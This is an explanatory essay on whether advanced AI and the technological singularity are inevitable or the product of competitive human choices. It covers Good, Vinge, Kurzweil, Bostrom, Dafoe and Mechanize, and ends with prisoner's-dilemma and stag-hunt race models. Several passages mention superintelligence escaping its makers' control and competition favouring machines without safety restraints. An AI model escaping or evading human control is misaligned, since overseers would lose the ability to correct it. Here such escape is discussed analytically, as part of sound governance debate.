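# Is advanced AI inevitable? Competition, human choice and the technological singularity

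## What the singularity is and what is disputed about its cause

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI so fast that people can no longer predict or control the change. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed versions of the idea since the 1950s, though for most of that time it was mostly a subject for futurists and science fiction. By the summer of 2026, some of the best-known executives in AI were saying it had begun.

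People disagree about what would cause the singularity. Some hold the inevitability thesis, that advanced AI will come whatever particular people, companies or governments decide. Others hold the competitive-choice view, that advanced AI comes from decisions people make because they fear rivals or want to beat them, and that those decisions could be different. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because they use "singularity" to mean different things and partly because "inevitable" covers several separate questions.

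### From von Neumann to Vinge

The term "singularity" comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value approaches infinity. When the term is applied to history, the function is the rate of progress.

In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark does not mention thinking machines or machines that improve themselves. In complex analysis, an *essential* singularity is a point near which a function settles toward no value, not even infinity, so the phrase suits unpredictability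 better than runaway growth. Nobody can tell from one remembered sentence whether either man meant it that strictly.

According to Ulam, most of his friend von Neumann's forecasts about the politics leading to the Second World War, and about the war itself, were amazingly accurate. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity would very likely follow almost immediately, but it did not. Ulam tentatively attributed this mistake to an "over-formalized game theory" approach to events, which may be a reason for caution about predicting the future of AI from rivalry alone.

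The machines came in with I. J. Good, a British statistician. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, traces Good's argument to 1959 and finds a forerunner in Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought that machines, once they began to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The best-known version is in Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It goes like this:

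1. Suppose someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, meaning one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than any human designer can, including machines better than itself.
4. Its successor is a better designer still and can repeat the step, and so can the successor's successor.
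5. Human intelligence falls far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often omit that condition when they quote the passage. For example, the extract in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends just before it.

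Good's argument has a gap that matters to the dispute about causes. He moved from the claim that the machine *could* design better machines to the claim that there *would* then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. For that to happen, somebody has to give the machine the job of designing a successor, supply the hardware and electricity, build what it designs, and then repeat the process. The gains must also not shrink too quickly from one round to the next, a condition that later writers have put into equations. Good gave a motive in the paper's opening line, where he wrote that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early, but he did not mention competition with a rival there.

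Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, gave the singularity its usual modern meaning in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). In his account, machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and begins to improve itself, and the change that follows is too rapid for people to foresee or control. Vinge credited Good with the essence of this runaway process but complained that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequence. A machine of the sort Good described would not be humanity's tool, Vinge wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The essay also contains an early argument that competition would defeat attempts to hold such machines back.

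The singularity is distinct from two related concepts, transformative AI and takeoff. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Even a system designed entirely by human engineers would qualify if it did enough of the world's work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a level that most writers call superintelligence. Forecasts differ on how long takeoff would last. If it lasted for decades, people might be able to follow and steer all of it, and the world would then have had transformative AI and a takeoff without a singularity in Vinge's sense.

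### "In the singularity"

People now use the term more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". According to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, described an earlier stage, with humanity "standing in the foothills of the singularity" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026).

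Altman uses "singularity" differently from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the term in 2005. Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people with machines around 2045, which would be an unmistakable break. Altman's June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" describes a gradual change with no single tipping point, in which each new ability soon becomes routine, daily life looks normal and people stay in control. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that every new thing AI learns to do can then count as another sign that the singularity has come. It is hard to see what would count as evidence against such a claim. Altman's version also leaves out the loss of human control, which the word was meant to describe.

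The same essay includes a starker claim: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes this line and then disputes much of the rest of the essay. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. The metaphor asserts the inevitability thesis without arguing for it.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered Altman within a week, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They reduced Vinge's definition to two conditions, that the system repeatedly improves itself and that machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and argued that current AI meets neither. They observed that a large language model's internal settings stay fixed once its training ends. Producing a smarter model requires another training run, with fresh data selected by people, tens of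 thousands of specialist chips and a great deal of energy. AI helps by generating training data and writing code, but people start the process. Riemer and Peter also rejected the comparison with human intelligence, arguing that it makes no sense to say one "surpasses" the other because the two don't share a single scale.

The argument from fixed settings is weaker than it looks, because Good's loop runs from a machine to its successor. A model that never changes could continue the loop by designing a better one. Their observation that people start every round is stronger, but it describes how companies organised their work in July 2026, and some of the field's leading researchers want to change that. In August Axios reported that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to launch Discovery Loop, a startup that aims to accelerate machine-learning research and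 eventually automate it.

The argument about ladders does not refute Good either, since a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task is ahead on any scale. It does count against the claim that today's systems, with their uneven strengths, have already overtaken people in general. Altman's claim was therefore premature on the classic definition. How long AI systems continue to fall short of that definition depends on what people in the companies decide to hand over to AI.

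### Who or what is the cause

Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel set out the competitive-choice view in "The Singularity Is Not What It Seems", a 2026 article in *The Atlantic*. They argue that a kind of singularity may already be here and that people made it. They describe an American economy that relies on AI spending, which by one estimate they cite has supplied about a third of the year's growth. They also describe students who hand in AI-written papers, teachers who return AI-written comments, and towns where people feel they have lost their say over enormous data centres nearby. Little of their evidence concerns machines that redesign themselves. They attribute these developments to incentives, capital, competitive pressure and poor safeguards, all of them human-made. The article ends with the line "It's not God in the machine; it's us." Wong and Warzel use the word "singularity" about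 as broadly as Altman does, but their conclusion is much less comforting.

People inside the companies give a similar account of their own motives. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports a public statement by Samuel Marks, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on how to supervise powerful AI systems. Marks says that the people who work most closely with the technology are the most alarmed by it, and that they keep working on it because of competition.

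Others in the same line of work say that superintelligence can't be stopped, but don't explain why. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed employee of a big AI lab on superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, regards such claims as a story that technology leaders promote, in which superintelligence is bound to come and only they can make it safe. That may be true of some executives, but it fits Teslo's source less well, because he sounded resigned and his worst fear was that everyone might die.

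Marks and Teslo's source could both be right, since competitive pressure may be what makes the singularity so hard to stop. Wong and Warzel's last line therefore settles less than it seems to, because showing that people caused something doesn't show that they could have prevented it.

A bank run shows the difference between causing an outcome and being able to stop it. The depositors' own decisions to withdraw ruin the bank, without any impersonal force. But a depositor who understands this and leaves her money in the bank loses her savings without saving the bank. The depositors could end the run together by not withdrawing, if each could trust the others to do the same. A government can end it by insuring deposits, which removes the reason to panic. Whether people could have stopped the run therefore depends on which people one means and what means they had of acting together.

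An AI engineer who resigns has made a real choice, but the outcome may not change if a colleague takes over the work. Showing that people are building advanced AI is therefore not enough to show that they could stop. One also has to identify a person or group with a workable alternative, and a group must be able to reach and keep an agreement. The inevitability thesis has the opposite weakness. Even if no single company could prevent advanced AI by giving up, it does not follow that the large governments, acting together, could not.

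### Whether, when and in what form

Asking whether advanced AI is inevitable raises at least three questions: whether it will arrive at all, when it will arrive, and in what form. Its form includes who controls it, how carefully its makers test it, how much authority it gets, and whether a few companies hold it or many people run it on their own machines.

Whether advanced AI will be built, when it will be built, and what it will be like to live with are separate questions. In his 1965 paper, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which is strong evidence against his date but hardly any evidence against the expectation that someone would eventually build one. Similarly, a person who thinks that no major country will halt AI for long while others continue can still believe that law, public pressure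 and people's preferences will decide most of what the technology is like to live with. Many people who call AI unstoppable probably believe something like this.

One way to separate the two accounts of the cause is to ask which of the three answers would change if no developer had a competitor to fear or beat, in business or among states.

If advanced AI would never come without competition, the competitive-choice view is right in its strongest version. If the same AI would come in the same year, competition matters little. That result would best support technological determinists, who hold that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. If AI would still come, but twenty years later and after much more testing, rivalry would explain its date and form. Its arrival would be due to other causes, chiefly technical momentum, the tendency of each advance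 to make the next one cheaper and easier, whoever pursues it. Both camps could claim that this result supports their view.

The test is hard to apply, even as a thought experiment, because rivalry is not the only motive for building AI. Altman also told the podcast that he had been waiting for this his whole life, as University of Sydney researchers Riemer and Peter note in their reply, and he expects it to be hugely positive. Good wanted the machine for the sake of human survival. Without competitors, there would still be people like them, investors who want a return and patients who want a cure. If they would have built advanced AI without rivals, the competitive-choice view is right that it results from human choices but wrong about what drives those choices.

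The result of the test also depends on how much rivalry one removes. A merger of all the American AI companies would end the competition among them but leave competition with China unchanged. The test applies only to choices made before a singularity in Vinge's sense, because after one, by definition, people no longer control the course of change.

All the evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe a world without rivalry. Game theorists can prove that, given certain payoffs, individually sensible choices may add up to a result nobody wants, but whether AI developers face those payoffs is a question of fact. The historical evidence includes inventions that several people reached at once and technologies that governments held back, though few of those technologies could help design their own successors. The conduct of companies and governments is the best guide to how they respond to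 rivals, and a poorer guide to their reasons. Studies of belief can show whether people who think AI is inevitable do less to stop it, but not whether they are right.

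## The argument that advanced AI is inevitable

People call advanced AI inevitable for several reasons. Some extrapolate from the past growth of technology. Some think researchers eventually discover whatever can be discovered, and others think competition leaves rivals no choice but to build advanced AI. These arguments have different flaws, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

The inevitability thesis also claims more than that advanced AI will be built. Someone can be quite sure that companies will build it because nobody with the power to stop them wants to, but that is only a prediction about what people will decide.

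In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) sort people in this debate into two camps. "Transformationalists" expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, to remake society. "Skeptics" doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists, among whom they count Vinge, Kurzweil and Altman, treat the change as certain, while weak ones treat it as likely. Weak skeptics are willing to forecast many decades ahead but expect slower change, while strong skeptics think such forecasts aren't worth making.

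### The long curve of progress

Kurzweil has made the most ambitious attempt to show that the change is certain. He started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and generalised it into what he calls the law of accelerating returns:

1. Each technology improves exponentially for a time and then levels off, so its progress traces an S-shaped curve.
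2. People use the old technology to build a new one, which rises along a steeper S-curve.
3. The succession of S-curves adds up to exponential growth in technology as a whole.
4. The same pattern runs back through the evolution of brains and of life to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, so it will continue.
5. Human and machine intelligence will therefore merge in the mid-2040s.

Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, accepts the S-curves but rejects the conclusion Kurzweil draws from them. He argues that anything that grows under competition eventually meets a limit, so the grand curve is also an S-curve, and the present may be near its middle. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

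Past data can't settle this. A quantity *x* that follows an S-curve toward a ceiling *K* grows at the proportional rate *r*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *r* is its initial rate. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is still growing at nine tenths of its initial rate, and most people who measured it would take it for an exponential. The ceiling becomes obvious only after growth has slowed a good deal. Modis made the opposite mistake in 2005, when he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, though he called the figure notional. Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at about 92% and still rising.

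The inevitability thesis depends more on what sustains the curve than on its shape. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggested in 2020 that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. If so, progress stays steady only if research effort doubles equally often, which requires somebody to hire the researchers and pay for their laboratories. The long trend is therefore partly the result of human decisions, and extending it assumes that people will keep making them. AI that did research could supply the effort instead, but people would have to build it first.

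Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division, has the same difficulty in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. As Fisher and Severini read him, he sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes explains it by demand, falling costs and producers' incentives. If incentives explain the growth, then different incentives would produce different growth, and the argument depends on those incentives rather than on a growth curve.

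### "Unless research stops"

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes that if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He calls this the technological completion conjecture. To conclude from it that people will eventually develop superintelligence, one must also assume that superintelligence is possible and that it is an important capability. The argument does not rely on trend curves, and it does not require competition, since curiosity and patience would be enough.

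The strength of the conjecture depends on what "effectively stop" means. If a lasting halt to AI research alone counts, the conjecture amounts to little more than the claim that AI will arrive unless people stop working on it, which no supporter of a ban would dispute. If only a halt to research in general counts, the conjecture is the bold claim that no civilisation can continue doing science while permanently avoiding one important branch of it.

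Nobody has proved the strong form of the claim that advanced AI is inevitable, but it has some support. A ban would have to hold year after year to prevent something that needs to be invented only once. Work in neighbouring fields, such as chip design and neuroscience, would also make the ban easier to break over time. This technical momentum would continue even without rivals, as long as people still wanted faster computers for other reasons.

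The conjecture includes no date, however. A ban that lasted three hundred years and then failed would be consistent with it. People who want to delay AI, or to make it safer first, can therefore accept everything Bostrom says here. He has long urged people to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, which would be pointless if the order in which technologies arrive were fixed.

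Fisher and Severini count Bostrom as a weak transformationalist because he wrote in 2009 that superintelligence was probably feasible and that progress would probably continue, but that neither was guaranteed. They are more critical of his conclusion in *Superintelligence* (2014), based on surveys of experts, that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century. Only 31% of the people approached for the more recent survey replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. People who already took AGI seriously were probably the most likely to answer. This is a fair criticism of the surveys as evidence, but progress since 2014 gives no reason to think that the enthusiasts expected too much.

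### Bans and the people they don't bind

Vinge's reasons changed over a decade. In 1983, Fisher and Severini report, he declared the singularity inevitable and said that the process that would bring it about was "not important". By 1993 he had added a cause. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he called the event "an inevitable consequence of the humans' natural competitiveness" and of what technology makes possible. The argument goes like this:

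1. Machines with greater than human intelligence are possible.
2. Every advance in automation gives its owner an advantage, which may be economic, military or even artistic.
3. A law or custom against such advances restrains only the people who obey it.
4. A ban therefore "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Vinge acknowledged doubts about whether such machines were possible. He mentioned the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who both argued against the idea of thinking machines, and a minority view that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. On that view, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. But he wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast still has a few years left. He also listed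 computer networks, links between people and computers, and biology as other routes to superhuman intelligence, which a ban on AI would leave open.

The argument is a good objection to a ban by one country. Vinge went further and said that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". It is unclear who the "someone else" would be in that case. It might be a government that breaks the agreement because it suspects others of breaking it, or a private group that no government notices. How likely either is depends on how easily someone could build the machine in secret, which is a question of inspection and cost rather than human competitiveness. Training a leading model today takes so much hardware and power that inspectors could find it far more easily than a project that needs only a clever programmer and a desktop computer,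 though that could change as chips and methods improve.

Vinge thought that competition would also shape what kind of machine people built. He argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able, so competition would favour versions without them. Though he considered the singularity inevitable, he thought people could influence what it would be like. "We are the initiators," he wrote, and compared the singularity to an avalanche that a small thing can set off. People could set the initial conditions and make some outcomes less hostile than others, though it might not be clear which actions would help.

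Fisher and Severini propose the name "competition explosion" for this part of Vinge's argument. They would add it to two processes that the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished in 2010 in arguments about the singularity. These are Good's intelligence explosion and a speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster ones in less and less time. Fisher and Severini make the proposal in a footnote and don't explain how a competition explosion would work, but the mechanism is easy to infer. A developer who thinks that the first to succeed will win everything spends more. Rivals see the spending, conclude that success must be near, and spend more themselves.

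A competition explosion could start years before an intelligence explosion, which requires a machine that can design its successor. A competition explosion only requires enough people to believe that somebody is about to build such a machine. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be in large part because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

### Selection between societies

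Vinge's argument is about what people want. Allan Dafoe's is about what happens to societies that want something else. Dafoe, a political scientist, developed it as an academic, under the name "military–economic adaptationism". He restated it in February 2025, by which time he directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In outline:

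1. Every society needs resources to keep up its way of life, and societies compete for resources through trade and, from time to time, war.
2. Some technologies make the societies that adopt them richer or stronger.
3. A society that refuses such a technology may go on as before for a while, but in the end the adopters either force it to change or take its resources.
4. Over long periods, therefore, useful technologies spread whatever people in any one society would have preferred.

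Dafoe wanted to rehabilitate technological determinism, which had a bad reputation. Writers of the 1960s to the 1980s, such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, had described technology almost as a being with its own aims. Later historians and sociologists studied how particular inventions came about, found only people who argued, guessed and often took wrong turns, and concluded that determinism was a mistake. An opponent of determinism had remarked that technology opens a door but forces nobody to go through it. Dafoe answered that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

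His main qualification is that the right explanation depends on scale. He observes that the more closely scholars look at events, the more they find that individual decisions and ideas explain them, while a broader view reveals more persistent patterns. He thinks both kinds of explanation can be right. The wind explains the ripples on a pond and the moon explains the tides, so an expert on ripples would be wrong to dismiss the moon. Similarly, a company's choice of product, or a city's choice between trams and buses, may depend entirely on the people involved, but the spread of firearms across the world over five centuries does not.

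Advanced AI is hard to place on either of these scales. Its effects may be as large as those of the industrial revolution, which suggests the distant view. But people in a handful of companies and governments are deciding how fast to build it over the next few years. By Dafoe's own account, character and ideas can matter a great deal over a period that short. He told 80,000 Hours that he had joined DeepMind partly because so much depends on who is in the room at pivotal moments.

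Dafoe's best example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, the government gathered gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says that the country lost the technology. That is probably too strong, since Japan still had matchlocks in the nineteenth century, but it had certainly fallen behind. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice had been "time limited", and that the West had set the limit.

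The story supports his argument, but it also shows that selection can be slow, since Japan kept to its choice for about two centuries. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, pointed out that the sea made this possible and that a country on the Asian steppe could not have held out so long. Wealthy states with strong defences may be able to resist for longer than most, at least until someone arrives with much better technology, as happened to Japan.

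A deeper problem is that selection can't begin until somebody has adopted the technology. Dafoe's theory explains well why a useful technology spreads once one society has it, but it is less informative about whether anyone must develop it in the first place. Perry already had his ships, but nobody yet has superintelligence to threaten anyone with, so the pressure developers feel today comes from what they expect rivals to have later.

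Dafoe's concept for this is "vicarious selection". Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building one plane after another and watching them crash. In the same way, leaders imagine how a rival might overtake them and act before it happens. Vicarious selection makes the theory more plausible, because it explains how competition can govern behaviour in peacetime. It also makes the conclusion less certain, because people can be wrong about what their rivals are doing, and a leader who foresees a dangerous contest may try to negotiate instead of joining it.

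The argument also depends on what counts as an advantage. In his thesis, Dafoe placed environmental selection above military and economic selection, because a society may beat all its neighbours and still ruin the environment it depends on. If the first superintelligence escaped its makers' control, they would have gained nothing by being first. Selection would then work against the adopters, but too late to help anyone else much.

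### "The future of AI is already written"

In October 2025 Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, published an unusually blunt defence of inevitability, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). It argues that the choice between building AI agents that replace workers and building tools that help them is a false one, because agents will be so much more useful that somebody will create them. In its view, people can decide only whether to hurry the process or leave it to others.

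Proponents of this argument think humanity is more like a stream running down into a valley than the ship's captain people like to picture. Banning some technologies and promoting others can put barriers in the stream's way, but the water will still reach the valley floor, only later. In their view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now.

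The argument has two parts. The first is that technologies form a "tech tree" that people discover rather than design. Each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. The evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once, and that societies with no contact arrive at similar solutions. The second part is that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". The conclusion is that full automation will come, because AI that can do any job would offer such advantages.

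Barnett and colleagues use the Aztecs as evidence that separate societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero, currency, a bureaucracy and a professional army, much as the Spanish did. Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the peoples of the region put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. He doesn't accept the usual explanation that they lacked suitable animals, because people can push a barrow, and the Incas had llamas but didn't build carts either.

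*No True Scotland*, another essay on the subject, objects that if a society counts as a civilisation only when it has certain technologies, it is circular to find that all civilisations have them. The essay also describes societies without obvious hierarchies that managed large coordinated works, including hunter-gatherers who built great fish traps in France and neolithic farmers who raised monuments such as Silbury in England.

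Barnett and colleagues also leave out that, within about two years of Cortés's arrival, the Spanish and their local allies had destroyed the Aztec state. The two societies had much in common, but not the ships and steel that mattered in a war, and conquest then removed many of the remaining differences. This is much closer to Dafoe's selection than to a technology tree that every society climbs by itself.

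Drago notices that the essay's claim narrows. At first it covers all technologies, but by the discussion of nuclear power and human cloning, it covers only those that give a quick and overwhelming advantage. The essay explains that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas could replace it, whereas nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them. A single generation of restraint on cloning is weak evidence of an exception, because cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone an advantage.

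Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because a technology is counted as decisive if it arrives and not decisive if it doesn't. The complaint is fair if people judge the advantage only afterwards. But they could also judge it in advance, and advanced AI would then be among the clearest cases, since it might do almost any work and help with almost any weapon. Drago's objection is therefore stronger against the general law of history than against its application to AI.

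The essay's list of failed bans has a different weakness. In each case, one state or side tried to keep something from rivals who wanted it and had not agreed to the ban. Catholic monarchies could not suppress Protestant printing. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, which spread over the internet anyway. These cases show that a ban fails when competitors aren't part of it, but not what happens when the main competitors all want the same restraint and can check on one another.

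Barnett and colleagues illustrate the final step of their argument with cleaning. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean one room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job. This is a good reason to expect strong demand for full automation, but a weaker reason to think that demand decides everything, because governments sometimes forbid profitable things. Barnett and colleagues respond that a nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world.

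This last claim changes what the image of the stream means. Water runs downhill because of gravity, which no agreement can change. By the essay's own account, the economy moves toward automation because companies and nations fear being left behind by their rivals. They can talk to each other, sign treaties and pass laws, even if they usually fail to agree.

The essay ends with an argument that people should want full automation sooner, for the cures and abundance it could bring, and a notice that Mechanize is hiring. Drago sees a contradiction, since nobody needs to recruit for something that will happen anyway. He compares the company with Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. But Barnett and colleagues can consistently believe that automation is certain and want it earlier, because they allow for delay. They can't also say that present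 choices hardly matter, because if a few years' difference is reason enough to found a company, it may also matter a good deal to people who want those years to prepare.

Drago also points out that Barnett had earlier estimated about a one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and about a two in three chance within a century. Mechanize expects taxes, investments and charity to support people whose wages collapse. Whether governments arrange that support before wages collapse depends partly on how much time they have.

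### Whether anyone can steer

Drago named his essay after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. He accepts that the internet could not have come before the industrial revolution, but argues that the inventions possible at a given level of technology don't have to come in a fixed order. Defences against cyberattacks, for example, need not come after the attacks. His main example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels were cheaper for a long time, but governments and investors paid for solar and wind power until they could compete. He also cites the Apollo programme, which put people on the moon well before the market would have.

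Apollo is an odd example for his purpose. The United States went to the moon because it was competing with the Soviet Union, so the case shows that rivalry can send technology in a new direction, not that people can escape rivalry. Renewable energy is a better example, but it replaces something people already had, and Barnett and colleagues would say that this is the kind of case in which societies can choose.

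Drago hopes for a similar substitute in AI. He wants systems that help people do their work, narrow tools that are superhuman in one field, and models that individuals own and control. He argues that with enough customers, these could improve quickly and compete with full automation. His company, Workshop Labs, is building this kind of AI, so he has a stake in the argument. When he wrote, he could fairly say that tools that assisted workers were more useful than agents that replaced them, but agents have improved a great deal since then, which weakens that part of his case.

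Dafoe is sympathetic to steering technology but doubtful about how much steering is possible. To change the order in which technologies are developed, someone has to find two workable paths and then foresee where each would lead. Finding the paths is hard because anyone who knew the next workable step could build a business on it, and foreseeing where they lead is even harder. Still, he regards the whole field of AI safety as an attempt to change the order, rather like inventing the seatbelt before the car.

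The two men would also disagree about timing. Drago believes that a few decisions brought general AI decades closer. These include Google's decision to publish its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. Dafoe thinks that such breakthroughs can't come before computing is cheap enough and are unlikely to come much later, because by then any doctoral student can afford the experiments. Barnett and colleagues make a similar observation about OpenAI's GPT-4. They estimate that the computing power needed to train it first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

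Dafoe's account makes a delay of several decades hard to believe, at least if computing keeps getting cheaper. But the supply of computing also depends on human choices. Barnett and colleagues base their estimate on the revenue of the chip company Nvidia, which is money that customers chose to spend. If customers had bought fewer chips, the window would have opened later.

Another objection to inevitability is that very small groups, and sometimes one person, have changed the course of history. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. If he had told his superiors the attack was real, a nuclear war might have followed, and there might be no AI industry today. So it can't be literally true that technology will develop the same way whatever anyone does.

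Petrov's case doesn't show that one person could stop AI, because preventing an invention requires everyone able to make it to keep holding back, whereas Petrov had to make the right judgement on one night. A very talented engineer who refuses to work on AI may be hard to replace. According to Drago, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when he refused, reportedly offered half a billion more. But as AI does more of the research, each refusal will make less difference.

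The history of printing can be used to support both sides. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it did not transform China as it later transformed Europe, partly because Chinese script requires thousands of characters and Latin script only a few dozen letters. One can conclude that circumstances decide what a technology does, or that people will return to a useful idea until circumstances suit it. Both conclusions seem right, which leaves little hope for a permanent ban on AI but gives people reason to care where, when and under whose control it arrives.

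### Rivalry as a cause that could change

Kurzweil's curve and Bostrom's conjecture don't depend on rivalry, but Vinge's and Dafoe's arguments do, as does much of Mechanize's argument apart from its image of the stream. Vinge and Dafoe therefore agree with the competitive-choice view that rivalry drives AI development, but disagree with it about whether people could do anything else.

Vinge said in 1993 that humans are responsible, so pointing this out does not answer his argument. A defender of the competitive-choice view has to show that the rivalry can change so that one side's restraint no longer lets another win. That might happen if the rivals could inspect each other's work, or if they came to believe that the winner would lose control of what it had built.

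Dafoe gives them some encouragement. He told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, and that people share much more of a global culture than they did a hundred or three hundred years ago. Rivalries can evidently weaken. Britain and France fought each other for centuries, and today neither chooses its technology out of fear that the other will invade. But Dafoe added that in almost any country, a warning about losing ground to an adversary can still push a government into action. The enmity between Britain and France also took generations to fade, and AI developers may have only a few years. Whether they could deliberately reduce their rivalry in that time depends on what each stands to gain by going ahead and how much each can find out about the others.

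## Race models: how separate choices can produce a result nobody wants

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two of its simplest models, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, show how developers could end up in a race they would all rather have avoided. The two models have a similar structure, but a prisoner's dilemma is much harder to escape.

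### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, are each close to building a superintelligence they are not sure they could control. Each can race, building it as fast as possible, or wait until the safety work is done. Each has to choose without knowing what the other will do. The tables show each developer's score for each outcome, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first.

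In a prisoner's dilemma, the scores are:

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, although both could have had 3. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) defines the dilemma as one in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate, but everyone is worse off when all refuse. Trust alone doesn't help, because a developer would still race even if it were certain that its rival would wait.

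The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau, which the political scientist Robert Jervis applied to international politics in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs after a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the others get nothing. For the two developers, the scores become:

| | B waits | B races |
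|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The 3 and the 4 have changed places, so each developer now prefers waiting together to winning alone. A should wait if B waits, but should still race if B races, since 2 is better than 1. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither developer can do better by changing its choice alone. Either both wait or both race, and the scores don't determine which.

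What decides it is how much each trusts the other. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the condition in general form. Let *p* be the probability that the rival waits. Let *a* be a developer's payoff if both wait, *b* its payoff if it waits alone, *c* if it races alone, and *d* if both race. Waiting is the better choice when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

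If the scores in the stag hunt table are treated as amounts, A should wait when *p* is above one half. If being left behind were a disaster, worth −7 instead of 1, A would have to be more than 90% sure that B would wait. If being left behind did little harm, and was worth 1.75, A would only have to be more than 20% sure. Two developers who both want to wait can therefore end up racing because neither is sure enough that the other will wait.

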